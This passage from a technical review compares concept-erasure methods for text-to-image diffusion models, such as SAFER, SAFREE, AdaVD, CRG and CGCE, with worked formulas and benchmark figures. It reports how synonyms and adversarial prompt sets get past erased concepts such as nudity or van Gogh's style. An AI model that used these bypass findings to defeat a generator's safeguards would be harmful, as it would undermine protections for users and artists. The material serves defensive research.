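A subspace is only useful if its directions cover the concept, and the concept's name may be a poor guide to those directions. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show this with van Gogh's style. They tested MACE and SPM, two methods that train small additions to the image generator. After either method removed the style, prompts with van Gogh's name no longer produced it, but "Vincent Gogh" brought some of it back, and "Starry Night", the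 title of his best-known painting, clearly brought it back.

Their own method, SAFER, builds the subspace as follows:

1. ChatGPT writes many prompts that share the concept and differ in everything else, such as "a painting of" some object "inspired by the style of" van Gogh.
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the vectors become the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much of the matrix each one accounts for. SAFER keeps the first, u, scaled to length 1.
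3. A learned token replaces the painter's name. Starting from a reference painting, a technique called textual inversion adjusts the vector of a new "word" until prompts that contain it lead the generator towards that painting. The first two steps then run again with this word.
4. Further paintings expand the subspace. Each one yields its own direction, and the method multiplies the projections together: P = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ), and so on, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.
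5. P goes into the weights of the generator's cross-attention layers, so every later prompt passes through it.

The last step makes the edit hard to switch off, even for someone who has the model's files. It also means that forbidden concepts can no longer be chosen for each request.

The reasoning behind the SVD is that each embedding is the sum of a multiple of one concept vector, a part for the object, and a remainder. If the objects vary at random, the concept vector should dominate. For prompts about Monet's style and about airplanes, the first direction accounted for most of the variance. But the published algorithm does not subtract an average embedding before the SVD, so a large first direction could partly reflect what all prompts have in common.

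Chen and colleagues have better evidence from images. Projecting out the first direction removed van Gogh's style and kept the object, while projecting out the second left the style in place. They also did the reverse and multiplied the part of the embedding along u. As the multiplier grew, images from sunflower and village prompts that mentioned no style became more like van Gogh's work. This is good evidence that u affects style. It also means that these prompts already had some content along u, since multiplication can only enlarge what is there, and SAFER would remove that content.

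*Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses projection to keep a concept instead of removing it. The researchers built a "cat edition" of Stable Diffusion by projecting every prompt into a subspace computed from prompts about cats. They joined each prompt's 77 token vectors into one vector of 59,136 numbers, projected it, and rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Prompts about dogs, cars or people then produced cats. All the prompts followed one short template of subject, verb, preposition and object, so the experiment shows that such a subspace exists for a narrow family of sentences.

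The Monet example shows why SAFER needs the later steps. A subspace built from prompts containing "Claude Monet" removed his style when a prompt used only his name, but not when it said "in the style of water lily". A token learned from *Water Lilies* fixed that case but left traces of Monet in the style of *Impression, Sunrise*. Only a subspace built from several paintings removed both. These comparisons cover only a few images, but they suggest that a direction computed from a name, as in Semantic Surgery, may miss much of what the name refers to.

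The expansion step has two weaknesses. The algorithm adds a painting only if it is similar enough to the first one, which keeps out stray images but also skips the paintings that would add the most. The directions for two paintings by the same person also probably overlap, so multiplying their projections leaves the kind of residue we saw with the birds.

SAFER's measured results show strong removal at a cost to everything else. On a scale of similarity to real paintings, removal lowered the score for van Gogh from 0.89 to 0.30, compared with 0.45 for MACE. Similarity for the other styles fell from 0.68 to 0.48. Chen and colleagues also removed each of ten everyday objects in turn and had CLIP classify the images:

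| | Erased object still recognised | Recognised from synonyms | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| SAFER | 8.2% | 8.0% | 91.1% |

SAFER gains 2.5 points on synonyms but loses 6 on the objects it should preserve. After cats were removed, recognition of the other nine objects fell to 86.4%. These losses seem to occur because the projection runs on every prompt, with no detection step to protect unrelated requests.

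### Projecting only the suspicious words

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) protects the rest of the prompt by choosing which tokens to edit. It describes the concept with several phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity, and uses their embeddings as the columns of C. For each token in the prompt, it averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the concept subspace. If leaving out a token moves the average away, the token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE flags a token when the distance measured without it is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

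This test probably works best when only one word in the prompt expresses the concept. If two words express it equally, leaving out either one still keeps the other in the average.

SAFREE then replaces each flagged vector p with

P_I (I − P_C) p,

where P_C projects onto the concept subspace and P_I projects onto the span of the averages it has just computed. The first operation takes out the concept, and the second keeps the result among vectors that resemble the original prompt. Yoon and colleagues describe the outcome as orthogonal to the concept, but the second projection can put some of it back, unless the two subspaces happen to be compatible.

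SAFREE also sets the number of denoising steps that use the edited embedding. This number is 10 times the sigmoid of one minus the cosine similarity between the original and projected embeddings, so it is always between five and nine. SAFREE adjusts the image features during generation as well.

In an ablation, Yoon and colleagues either projected the flagged tokens or replaced them with the embedding of an empty token. They tested both methods on two sets of prompts that attackers had optimised to produce nudity. On the first set, attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time with projection and 43.0% with replacement. On the second, they succeeded 59.7% of the time with projection and 51.2% with replacement. Projection gave slightly better images for ordinary prompts. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from finding the right tokens, while projection mainly helps preserve image quality.

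SAFREE has a similar trade-off to SAFER when removing a painter's style. After SAFREE removed van Gogh, GPT-4o identified his style in 35% of the images, down from 95%. With RECE, which edits the generator's weights, the figure was 80%. But GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying other artists fell from 95% to 85% with SAFREE and to 93% with RECE, and SAFREE changed those artists' images more than any competing method did.

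### Projection inside cross-attention

*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies projection in cross-attention, where the text enters the image. The keys mainly control where something appears, and the values mainly control what it looks like. The method, AdaVD, leaves the keys alone and projects the target concept out of the values in every layer. A value is the token vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so this is still linear arithmetic on the text, but two concepts may overlap more in one layer's values than in another's.

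AdaVD also avoids the position mismatch that complicates subtraction. It takes the vector of the concept's last word, such as "gogh", which already contains information from the words before it. It copies this vector to every position except the start token, so the method compares each prompt token with the same target.

For one concept, the new value at each position is

v − δ (t·v / t·t) t,

where v is the prompt's value and t is the target's. With δ = 1 this is plain projection. Wang and colleagues found that plain projection could remove too much from unrelated prompts, so they made δ a sigmoid of the cosine between t and v. Projection thus ends up with something like Semantic Surgery's presence score, except that AdaVD computes one for each token. For several concepts, it first turns their values into directions at right angles, which handles overlap in the same way as the matrix P.

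The comparisons use CLIP score and Fréchet inception distance (FID). CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, so a lower score for a removed concept means better removal. FID measures how far the statistics of images generated after the edit differ from those generated before it, so it should stay low for concepts the method ought to preserve. When Wang and colleagues removed Snoopy, his CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 20.3, about as far as with MACE. The FID for images of Mickey Mouse was 5.7, compared with 118.0 for MACE and 33.1 for SPM.

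Those FID figures are impressive, but each test prompt named either a removed concept or a preserved one. For a Mickey prompt, the sigmoid is close to zero, so the prompt passes through almost unedited. The scores don't measure how well Mickey is preserved when a prompt names both him and Snoopy.

#### The shared structure in a target vector

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) argues that the target's value vector in AdaVD contains more than the target. The vector for Snoopy also represents what cartoon characters have in common, and the vector for a celebrity also represents faces in general, so projecting it out damages other characters and other faces. Projecting out the raw vector for "dog" has the same fault, because it also removes the baseline.

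Their method, CARE, keeps AdaVD's formula but changes the direction. It records the values of a few concepts to preserve, called anchors, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix B. With M anchors, the new direction is

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t.

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are strong among the anchors and leaves the other parts relatively large. γ controls the strength of this effect. When γ is very large, the anchors have no influence and d points the same way as t.

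In the worked example, let t be the raw vector for "dog", (1, 2, 0), and let the only anchor be the baseline, (1, 0, 0). With γ = 0.1, d points along (1, 22, 0), so it contains almost none of the baseline. Projecting d out of "a dog on a beach" gives (0.92, −0.04, 1.5). The error is 0.19, down from 0.94 with the raw vector.

The published results mostly favour CARE over AdaVD. After removing Bruce Lee, CARE had a CLIP score of 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD, and an FID of 5.9 for images of Tom Cruise, compared with 13.1. CARE also did better on every measure when removing Snoopy alone. When Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved other concepts better but removed Mickey less completely. Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE, 19.9 with AdaVD and 26.6 with the unedited model.

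In Upman and colleagues' own test, γ behaved more like a switch than the continuous dial between removal and preservation that they describe. Bruce Lee's score was 30.0 at γ = 0.10, barely below the unedited model's 30.8, but fell to 17.2 at γ = 0.20. Above 0.20, the score hardly changed.

Anchors closely related to the target gave the worst results, with weaker removal and more damage to the preserved face. If the anchors resemble Bruce Lee too closely, CARE treats the features that make him recognisable as shared structure and keeps them. This is a problem because related concepts most need protection.

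#### An exact version of the same conflict

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this conflict in edits to the generator's weights. An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, uses least squares to choose new weights W. The goal is for the target's vector c to produce the output of a neutral concept, and for a list of preserved concepts to produce their old outputs. The least-squares solution is a compromise between these two aims. Zhang and colleagues prove that a preserved concept's output must move by at least λ times as much as the target's, where λ measures the overlap between the two concepts.

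Their alternative has two steps:

1. Project c onto a subspace of safe concepts. The result, c*, is the part of the target that can stay.
2. Change the weights only along directions at right angles to every preserved embedding.

If the columns of U are such directions, of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and x = Uᵀc is the part of the target that lies along them, the change to the original weights W₀ is

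ΔW = W₀(c* − c) xᵀUᵀ / |x|².

Multiplying ΔW by a preserved embedding gives zero, so that embedding's output stays exactly the same. Multiplying ΔW by the target embedding c gives W₀(c* − c), so the target's output becomes that of c*. The edit requires no iterative training.

The size of the change is |W₀(c* − c)| / |x|. If the target lies almost entirely in the span of the preserved concepts, x is close to zero and the change can become very large, with unpredictable effects on every concept not on the preserved list. The guarantee also applies only to particular vectors. A word's vector depends on its context, so a guarantee that is exact for "cat" on its own is only approximate for "cat" in a long prompt.

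### Why a broad concept needs several prototypes

Snoopy looks much the same in every picture, but violence can appear as bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples and reports that SAFREE removes only some of them.

Projecting out a single direction can fail to remove a concept. If bloodshed lies at (3, 0) and riots at (0, 3), their average points along (1, 1). Projecting that direction out of bloodshed leaves (1.5, −1.5), so the vector loses less than a third of its length. Projecting out the subspace spanned by both would remove bloodshed completely, but covering many kinds of violence would require a larger subspace, which would remove more wanted content.

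Cai and colleagues instead keep the kinds of a concept separate and target the one that a prompt most resembles. For each broad concept, they wrote 400 prompts and 400 counterparts that omit only the concept. They generated four images from each prompt and subtracted the CLIP image embeddings of the second group from those of the first. They then clustered these differences into 16 groups and used the centre of each group as a prototype. Since the generator takes text embeddings, they learned a short sequence of token vectors to match each prototype.

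For a new prompt, the method picks the closest prototype if the similarity exceeds a threshold, then steers the generator away from that prototype at each denoising step. This is negative guidance, which subtracts one of the generator's noise predictions from another and leaves the prompt embedding unchanged.

Cai and colleagues tested the prototypes on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. An automatic detector flagged 5.2% of the images made with the prototypes, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE, 10.0% for AdaVD and 35.6% for the unedited model. AdaVD's rate ranged from 2.7% for sexual content to 17.5% for shocking content, as expected if a single direction suits some concepts better than others. But the prototypes also did worst on shocking content, with 10.1% of images flagged.

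The comparison changes both the number of directions and how they are used, so it can't show that several prototypes are better than one. A separate test on sexual content does show this. As the number of prototypes rose from 1 to 16, the detection rate fell, but the images also matched their prompts less well. With still more prototypes, much of the match returned while detections stayed low. Cai and colleagues use one prototype for a painter's style, which fits badly with SAFER's finding that Monet's style needs several paintings.

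They also tested AdaVD's side effects by removing the styles of three painters together. AdaVD's images of unerased concepts differed from the originals by 0.74 on a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means no change, compared with 0.52 for SAFREE and 0.18 for their own method. The low FIDs in AdaVD's own tests may therefore not carry over to other prompts and settings.

### Subtracting only what the prompt did not ask for

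Orthogonal Drift Correction (ODC) subtracts the part of the unwanted embedding that lies at right angles to the prompt, whereas the methods above remove the part of the prompt that lies along the concept. Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026) designed ODC to make images match their prompts better, for instance by removing extra violinists.

The method generates a first image and embeds both image and prompt with BLIP-2, a model that places the two in a common space. The difference between these embeddings represents the error. ODC discards the part of it that lies along the prompt's embedding and looks up the words closest to the remainder in a vocabulary of about 323,000 entries. It encodes those words with the generator's own text encoder, which gives an unwanted embedding u. The corrected prompt embedding is

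e − α (u − (e·u / e·e) e),

where α sets the strength. The method then generates a second image, which roughly doubles the time.

The bracket protects whatever the prompt and the unwanted words have in common. Take "a dog on a beach" at (1, 1.8, 1.5), let u be the dog direction (0, 2, 0), and set α to 1. The result is about (1.55, 0.80, 2.33), which keeps nearly half of the original dog component and has a larger beach component. If the prompt and the unwanted embedding are the same, the formula removes nothing. That is sensible when the aim is to respect the prompt, but it makes ODC a poor choice for a company that wants to remove something its users keep asking for.

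Kamali and colleagues compared ODC with plain subtraction on 300 imaginative prompts, using the image generator SDXL. The average CLIP score was 30.31 without any edit. Subtracting the embeddings of the unwanted words raised it to 30.97, correcting for the whole error raised it to 31.49, and using only the orthogonal part of the error raised it to 31.74. The last step accounts for only 0.25 of the 1.43-point gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred ODC's images to the unedited ones in 61.8% of non-tied votes.

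## The case for acting later in the model, or nonlinearly

Subtraction and projection are both linear edits, and most versions apply them to vectors computed from the text alone. The image generator turns these vectors into a picture through many nonlinear layers, so a simple change to the prompt embedding can have a complicated effect on the image. Some researchers therefore think it is better to act later, by editing the generator's predictions or learning the concept from its internal activations. Others still edit embeddings but doubt that one fixed direction can remove a concept, so they compute a new direction for each embedding.

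### Linear structure in the noise predictions

At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise in the half-finished picture. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) argues that concepts should combine by addition in this estimate. The argument is based on probability theory and applies to any network that has learned its task well.

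Apart from a factor that depends only on the step, the noise prediction equals the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image given the prompt. Suppose "dog" affects one part of a picture and "beach" affects another, independently. The probability of the picture is then a product:

p(picture | dog, beach) = p(dog part | dog) × p(beach part | beach) × a factor that depends on neither.

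The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The score therefore has one term for the dog and another for the beach, and removing the dog changes only the dog's term. Additive compositionality can thus be derived for the score, while Semantic Surgery gives no such derivation for text embeddings.

The derivation requires the two concepts to affect the picture independently, a condition that Wang and colleagues call causal separability. Sex and species are their example of a pair that fails it. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows "male" regardless of species. When they tested this case, the method failed, as the theory predicts. Even a dog on a beach probably meets the condition only roughly, since the dog hides some of the sand and casts a shadow.

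The method, Concept Algebra, works as follows:

1. Write prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman".
2. At each denoising step, compute the noise prediction for each of these prompts and subtract the first from the others. The differences span the concept subspace for that step.
3. Take the part of the user's noise prediction that lies in this subspace and replace it with the corresponding part from another prompt.

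If P projects onto the subspace and ε is the noise prediction, the edited prediction is

(I − P) ε(user's prompt) + P ε(replacement prompt).

A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so two prompts are enough for a concept with two values. Since the last step replaces a concept instead of deleting it, removing van Gogh's style requires choosing a prompt that supplies another style or a neutral one.

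Wang and colleagues tested Concept Algebra on 49 unlikely pairs of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6% of cases, ordinary prompting in 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's noise prediction without projecting in 16.4%. In the rest, they judged all three bad. This supports projection over plain addition, but the task was to add a style, which is easier to check than removing a concept.

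Generation normally needs two noise predictions per step, one for the prompt and one for the empty prompt. Concept Algebra needs up to five in the simplest case, and more for a concept with many values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and present the mathematical framework as their main contribution.

This argument shows that noise predictions should be additive under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that text embeddings aren't additive. If they are additive enough, one subtraction before generation would also remove the concept, with almost no extra computation.

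### Measuring the concept at every step

The "negative prompt" box in many interfaces also works on noise predictions. Let p be the prediction for the user's prompt, n the prediction for the unwanted concept and u the prediction for the empty prompt. Negative guidance replaces p with

p − λ(n − u).

This is the Semantic Surgery operator with noise predictions in place of embeddings and a fixed strength λ in place of the presence score. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed strength works well, because a large λ distorts harmless pictures and a small one fails against prompts that attackers designed to evoke the concept.

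Their method, CRG, estimates the concept's presence at each step from

|p − u|² − |p − n|² = 2p·(n − u) + |u|² − |n|².

The left side is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the concept's prediction than to the empty prompt's. The first term on the right resembles the dot product behind Semantic Surgery's presence score. The other two terms correct for the baseline, so a value of zero always means that p is equally far from both. Semantic Surgery has no such correction, so its thresholds can be negative.

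CRG accumulates this quantity over the steps so far and adds a term, weighted by k, for the current guess at the finished picture. If the total exceeds a threshold τ, CRG makes the smallest change to p that brings it back to τ. The solution is

p − ω(n − u), with ω = (total − τ) / (k|n − u|²).

Suppose the two coordinates stand for dog and beach, with invented values of (0, 0) for u, (2, 0) for n and (1.8, 1.5) for the user's prompt. With a threshold of zero and no earlier steps, ω is 0.4 and the dog coordinate falls to 1.0, halfway between a dog and no dog. Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because this removed concepts more reliably. The larger correction would lower the dog coordinate to 0.36, further than the threshold requires.

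CRG resists attacks much better than fixed guidance. On P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 85.4% of the time without a defence. The rate was 52.9% with SAFREE, 33.8% with fixed negative guidance and 2.6% with CRG. On another set, MMA-Diffusion, 16.4% of attacks still succeeded against CRG. Violence was harder to remove, and 25% to 30% of attacks succeeded.

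Choi and colleagues also asked 30 people which of five painters' styles each image resembled. The participants recognised van Gogh in 83.7% of the unedited images meant to be in his style and in 25.9% after CRG, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy for the other four painters hardly changed. The results with GPT-4o were less favourable, as its accuracy for the other painters fell from 90% to 78%.

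Subtraction is faster. CRG takes 4.80 seconds per image instead of 3.20 because it needs a third noise prediction at each step, and removing two concepts takes 6.42 seconds. Generation can slow down much more as the number of concepts grows. In *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark of removal methods, most methods took about 7 seconds per image with 50 concepts to remove, but SEGA, an earlier method that guides generation, took 170. Semantic Surgery avoids this slowdown because it encodes all the active concepts as one text.

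CRG also changes many harmless pictures. On ordinary captions, the FID between images made with and without it was 36.1, which is better than the 51.7 for fixed guidance, but unchanged images would give zero. Raising τ from 30 to 45 lowered the FID to 31.2 but let more MMA-Diffusion attacks succeed. Semantic Surgery, by contrast, does not change prompts below its threshold. However, CRG's estimate depends on the picture as it forms, so it may detect a concept that the generator adds on its own, as in latent concept persistence.

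### Learning the concept from cross-attention

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes its concept directions from the generator but applies them without slowing generation. Its method, CASE, records the output of each cross-attention layer while the generator makes pictures of the concept. The same text vector can produce different outputs depending on the layer, the step and the half-finished picture. The paper argues that directions computed from a few text embeddings miss this variation, and therefore miss many of the ways people ask for the concept.

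To test this, the researchers wrote six short prompts for each concept, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". They built one subspace from the text embeddings of these prompts and another from the activations. In each subspace, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the six prompts from similar prompts for nine related concepts. They then tried the classifiers on new prompts that describe the target concept in more natural and varied language. The text classifier recognised 12% of these prompts and the activation classifier about 65%. Six activation vectors did almost as well as 600, so the larger amount of activation data does not explain the gap.

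The test measures only how many target prompts each classifier caught, not how often it would flag unrelated prompts. A better threshold might have helped the text classifier. Semantic Surgery, which sets its threshold separately, removed the object for most paraphrased prompts. Low recall from one text classifier therefore doesn't show that text directions are useless.

The image results are stronger evidence. The target still appeared in 13.9% of CASE's images on average when the method used activations, and in 39.2% when it used text embeddings with everything else unchanged. Both versions preserved related concepts almost equally well. More natural prompts improved removal with text embeddings, but adding more of them also damaged related concepts.

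The timing of the activations matters too. When the researchers recorded a single denoising step instead of ten, the target appeared in 74.1% of images. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) likewise argues that a concept's trace in cross-attention changes during generation. Its method, which varies the strength and directions of removal over time, removed concepts more thoroughly than a constant version and recovered most of the image quality that version had lost.

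CASE's advantage depends on the concept. The following figures compare it with AdaVD, which projects a text-derived direction out of the cross-attention values. They show how often an automatic detector still found the removed concept:

| Removed concept | Ordinary prompts: AdaVD | Ordinary prompts: CASE | Adversarial prompts: AdaVD | Adversarial prompts: CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 2.1% | 13.9% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
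| Elon Musk | 0.0% | 10.4% | 66.7% | 8.4% |
| Picasso's style | 51.8% | 28.1% | 39.1% | 24.5% |
| Nudity | 38.2% | 1.6% | 70.1% | 2.7% |

On ordinary prompts for Pikachu and Musk, AdaVD removed the target more completely than CASE and preserved related concepts at least as well. Pikachu and Musk have distinctive names, so one text vector may be enough when the prompt uses the name. AdaVD did much worse on adversarial prompts, which often avoid the name. For style and nudity, CASE did better on both kinds of prompt, possibly because these concepts can appear in many forms.

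Preparing CASE to remove a character, celebrity or style takes about 600 short generation runs, with ten random starting points for each of 60 prompts. CASE then builds the projection into the generator's weights, so it adds no time per image. But the edit is permanent, as with SAFER, and unlike subtraction, CASE needs a list of related concepts to preserve. Without that list, it removed the target almost completely but badly damaged related concepts.

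### Keeping edits near natural embeddings

A straight-line edit can also move an embedding outside the region that real inputs occupy, which is probably only a small part of the space of possible vectors. The overshoot in the worked example may have done this.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, assume that natural representations lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, called a manifold. Their hypothesis is that, for the same amount of concept removal, an edit along the manifold does less damage to everything else. The method has four steps:

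1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the representations. Its gradient at each one gives the direction that changes the prediction fastest.
2. Find the representation's nearest neighbours among unedited ones, and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
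4. Move the representation by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The method repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds. The direction can change each round and differs between representations, so the whole edit can follow a curve. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies two linear edits. One of them, LEACE, removes everything a linear classifier could use to recover the concept.

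Avitan and colleagues tested these methods in 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The other 80 use CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, with 40 facial attributes to erase and two sets of other attributes to preserve for each. After each edit, the researchers trained a new nonlinear classifier to recover the erased concept and measured how much accuracy fell on something the edit should preserve, such as a person's profession when the target is gender.

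In the language-model settings, this accuracy could fall by at most three percentage points. After LEACE, the new classifier still beat always guessing the most common answer by 18.6 points on average. After MANCE++, it had no advantage on average in the 37 settings that met the limit. A version without the manifold constraint met the limit in 30 settings and left an advantage of 9.8 points. In the CLIP settings with the most closely related attributes to preserve, MANCE++ met the limit for 34 of 40 attributes, while Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, met it for 15.

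The comparison with the unconstrained version favours the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. The unconstrained version also used one step size for every representation, whereas MANCE++ adjusts the step to the distance of the neighbours, so some of the gain could come from this adjustment.

These experiments also have limited bearing on prompts. None of the 119 settings involved generating an image, and the CLIP embeddings came from photographs, not from the token sequences that Stable Diffusion uses. MANCE also has a different goal, which is to edit representations until a classifier can't tell which ones had the concept. If it moved prompts with and without a dog to the same midpoint, the classifier would fail, but the generator might still draw a dog.

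The sycophancy results also support the case for linear edits, because the linear steps alone removed almost everything the classifier could use. Nonlinear erasure is much slower. In a timing test on gender, MANCE took about eight minutes on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre graphics card, while LEACE took 3.7 seconds. MANCE then needs to search for neighbours again for each new input, which would add computation to every prompt.

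### Following a classifier's gradient

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) edits the prompt embedding before generation, as Semantic Surgery does, but uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed concept direction. A language model writes 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that includes the concept, such as nudity, and one that doesn't. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings. It compares each token in the prompt with the tokens of a short description of the concept. This comparison also shows which words matter most.

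If the classifier puts the probability of the concept at 0.5 or less, the embedding stays unchanged. Otherwise the method moves the embedding e in the direction that lowers this probability:

new e = e − η |e| g / |g|,

where g is the classifier's gradient, with more weight on the important tokens. The method recalculates g and repeats the step until the probability is low enough or it reaches a set number of steps. Since g depends on the whole prompt, "nude" can lead to a different edit in a sentence about a statue than in one about a photograph.

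Each step has length η|e|. Nguyen and Patel set η to 1 for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a single step is as long as the embedding itself. MANCE, the other nonlinear method, caps each step at a tenth of the distance to nearby examples, which rules out a step that large.

CGCE removes nudity well in several generators. It cut the success rate of P4D attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 75.7% to 4.4%, while SAFREE cut it to 48.9%. On Ring-A-Bell, another set of adversarial prompts, CGCE cut the rate in FLUX from 97.2% to 0.7%, while SAFREE only lowered it to 87.9%. In the video model CogVideoX-5B, CGCE reduced the share of unsafe frames on one benchmark from 36.4% to 3.0%. The attack that optimises prompts against each defence was more successful against CGCE, producing nudity 27.5% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

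In the attack results, a picture counts as safe if a detector finds no nudity in it, so a ruined picture would also pass. Nguyen and Patel measured image quality on ordinary captions, but about 93% of these go through unedited because the classifier doesn't flag them. For nudity, the quality measurements are therefore weak evidence of how much of the user's request survives an edit as large as the embedding. The classifier wrongly flagged 7.2% of ordinary captions with CLIP embeddings and 11.3% with T5 embeddings.

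After training, CGCE takes little more time than subtraction, at 2.76 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 4.02 for SAFREE. But each concept needs its own classifier, which takes about 440 seconds to train. At that rate, training classifiers for 100 celebrities would take about 12 hours, and a generator with a different text encoder would need a new set of classifiers. Semantic Surgery can add a celebrity by encoding the name, if its existing threshold suits the new concept.

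## What the statistical tests of linearity show

One subtraction is enough if the embeddings are sufficiently regular; otherwise, the edit needs a trained classifier or a curved path. Researchers have tested CLIP and several language models for this regularity, but most of their tests measure something weaker than the additive compositionality that subtraction requires.

### Separating prompts with and without a concept

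The presence score in Semantic Surgery relies on linear separability, and Xiong and colleagues tested this for four concepts: "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For each concept, a program wrote three groups of 100 prompts:

- Prompts that name the concept, such as "a wooden chair in studio photography".
- Prompts that use a synonym or close variant, such as "seat" for "chair".
- Prompts that replace the concept with another of the same kind, such as "lamp" for "chair" or "blue" for "red", and keep the rest of the description similar.

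Histograms of the cosine between each prompt embedding and the concept direction showed clearly higher values for prompts that named the concept than for prompts with a replacement. Prompts with synonyms had cosines that mostly overlapped with those of prompts naming the concept. For all four concepts, a threshold could separate prompts with the concept from those with a replacement, with little or no overlap.

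The replacement prompts make this a reasonably hard test. A prompt for a lamp in a studio photograph differs from one for a chair in a studio photograph almost only in the object, so the cosine can't separate the groups by photographic style alone. The synonyms matter because a filter that only detects the word "chair" would be no better than a list of banned words.

The evidence is still limited. Xiong and colleagues give no error rates, and they chose the thresholds by looking at the same prompts that they display. Even if none of 100 prompts fell on the wrong side of a threshold, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. All the prompts also came from one generator that combined items from fixed lists. In the object experiments, many of the freer paraphrases sat close to the threshold.

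Even a perfect threshold on the cosine would show only that the method can detect the concept. The cosine is a single number, while a prompt embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 59,136 entries. Let d be the prompt's embedding minus the embedding of the same prompt without the concept. Subtracting the concept direction v then leaves an error of d − v. A threshold works as long as d has a large enough component along v to stand out from the variation among other prompts. It does not limit the component of d perpendicular to v, which no multiple of v can remove.

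If d and v have the same length, the error depends only on the cosine between them. The table gives the distance to the concept-free embedding after the edit, as a share of the distance before it:

| Cosine between d and v | After subtracting v | After subtracting the best multiple of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 45% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 66% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 122% | 97% |

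Let d be the difference between the prompt's embedding and the correct embedding without the concept. Subtracting v brings the prompt's embedding closer to the correct one only if the cosine between v and d is greater than |v| / (2|d|). If v and d have the same length, a cosine of 0.5 leaves the distance unchanged. The concept could still be perfectly separable at a cosine of 0.5 or even 0.25 if other prompts vary little along v. The histograms don't show this cosine, because nobody computed d.

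### Sums of parts in CLIP

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, gave the first systematic account of additive structure in CLIP's text embeddings. They take phrases built from interchangeable parts, such as three colours and two objects, and call the embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum with one vector per part:

u(green house) = u₀ + u(green) + u(house).

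Here u₀ is the average embedding of all six phrases. Trager and colleagues call the other two vectors ideal words, and compute them from averages too. For example, u(green) is the average embedding of all the green objects minus u₀. They prove that these vectors give the closest additive approximation to any set of embeddings, whether or not the set is additive.

Exact additivity would be a strong restriction. Six decomposable vectors span at most four dimensions, rather than the six that unrelated vectors span. Additivity would also mean that changing "red" to "green" moves "bike" and "house" by the same vector, which subtraction depends on.

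Trager and colleagues also work out when to expect this. CLIP turns the dot product of a text embedding and an image embedding into a probability that the text and image belong together. If the image embeddings span the whole space, the text embeddings are decomposable exactly when the parts of the caption are independent given any image. For example, once you have seen the image, knowing the object word should not help you predict the colour word. Concept Algebra assumes a similar condition for noise predictions, and both conditions fail for some pairs of concepts.

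"Green house" is one of those pairs, because it also suggests a greenhouse. Trager and colleagues generated images from the phrase with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that "house" changed the meaning of "green". They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects and passed the sum u₀ + u(green) + u(house) to the generator, which produced green-coloured houses. They joined all the token vectors into one long vector for this experiment, so it concerns the same kind of embedding that Semantic Surgery edits. The experiment shows that a sum of parts can make a usable prompt embedding, but also that the real embedding of "a green house" differs from that sum, so subtracting "green" from it would not leave an ordinary house.

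#### Classifying images with sums

To test additivity on a larger scale, Trager and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs with an attribute and an object. The MIT-States dataset has 115 attributes and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible captions. UT Zappos has 16 attributes and 12 kinds of shoe. The researchers compared each image with the embedding of every full caption, with embeddings of the attribute and the object encoded separately, and with ideal words. The last two methods need only 360 vectors for MIT-States.

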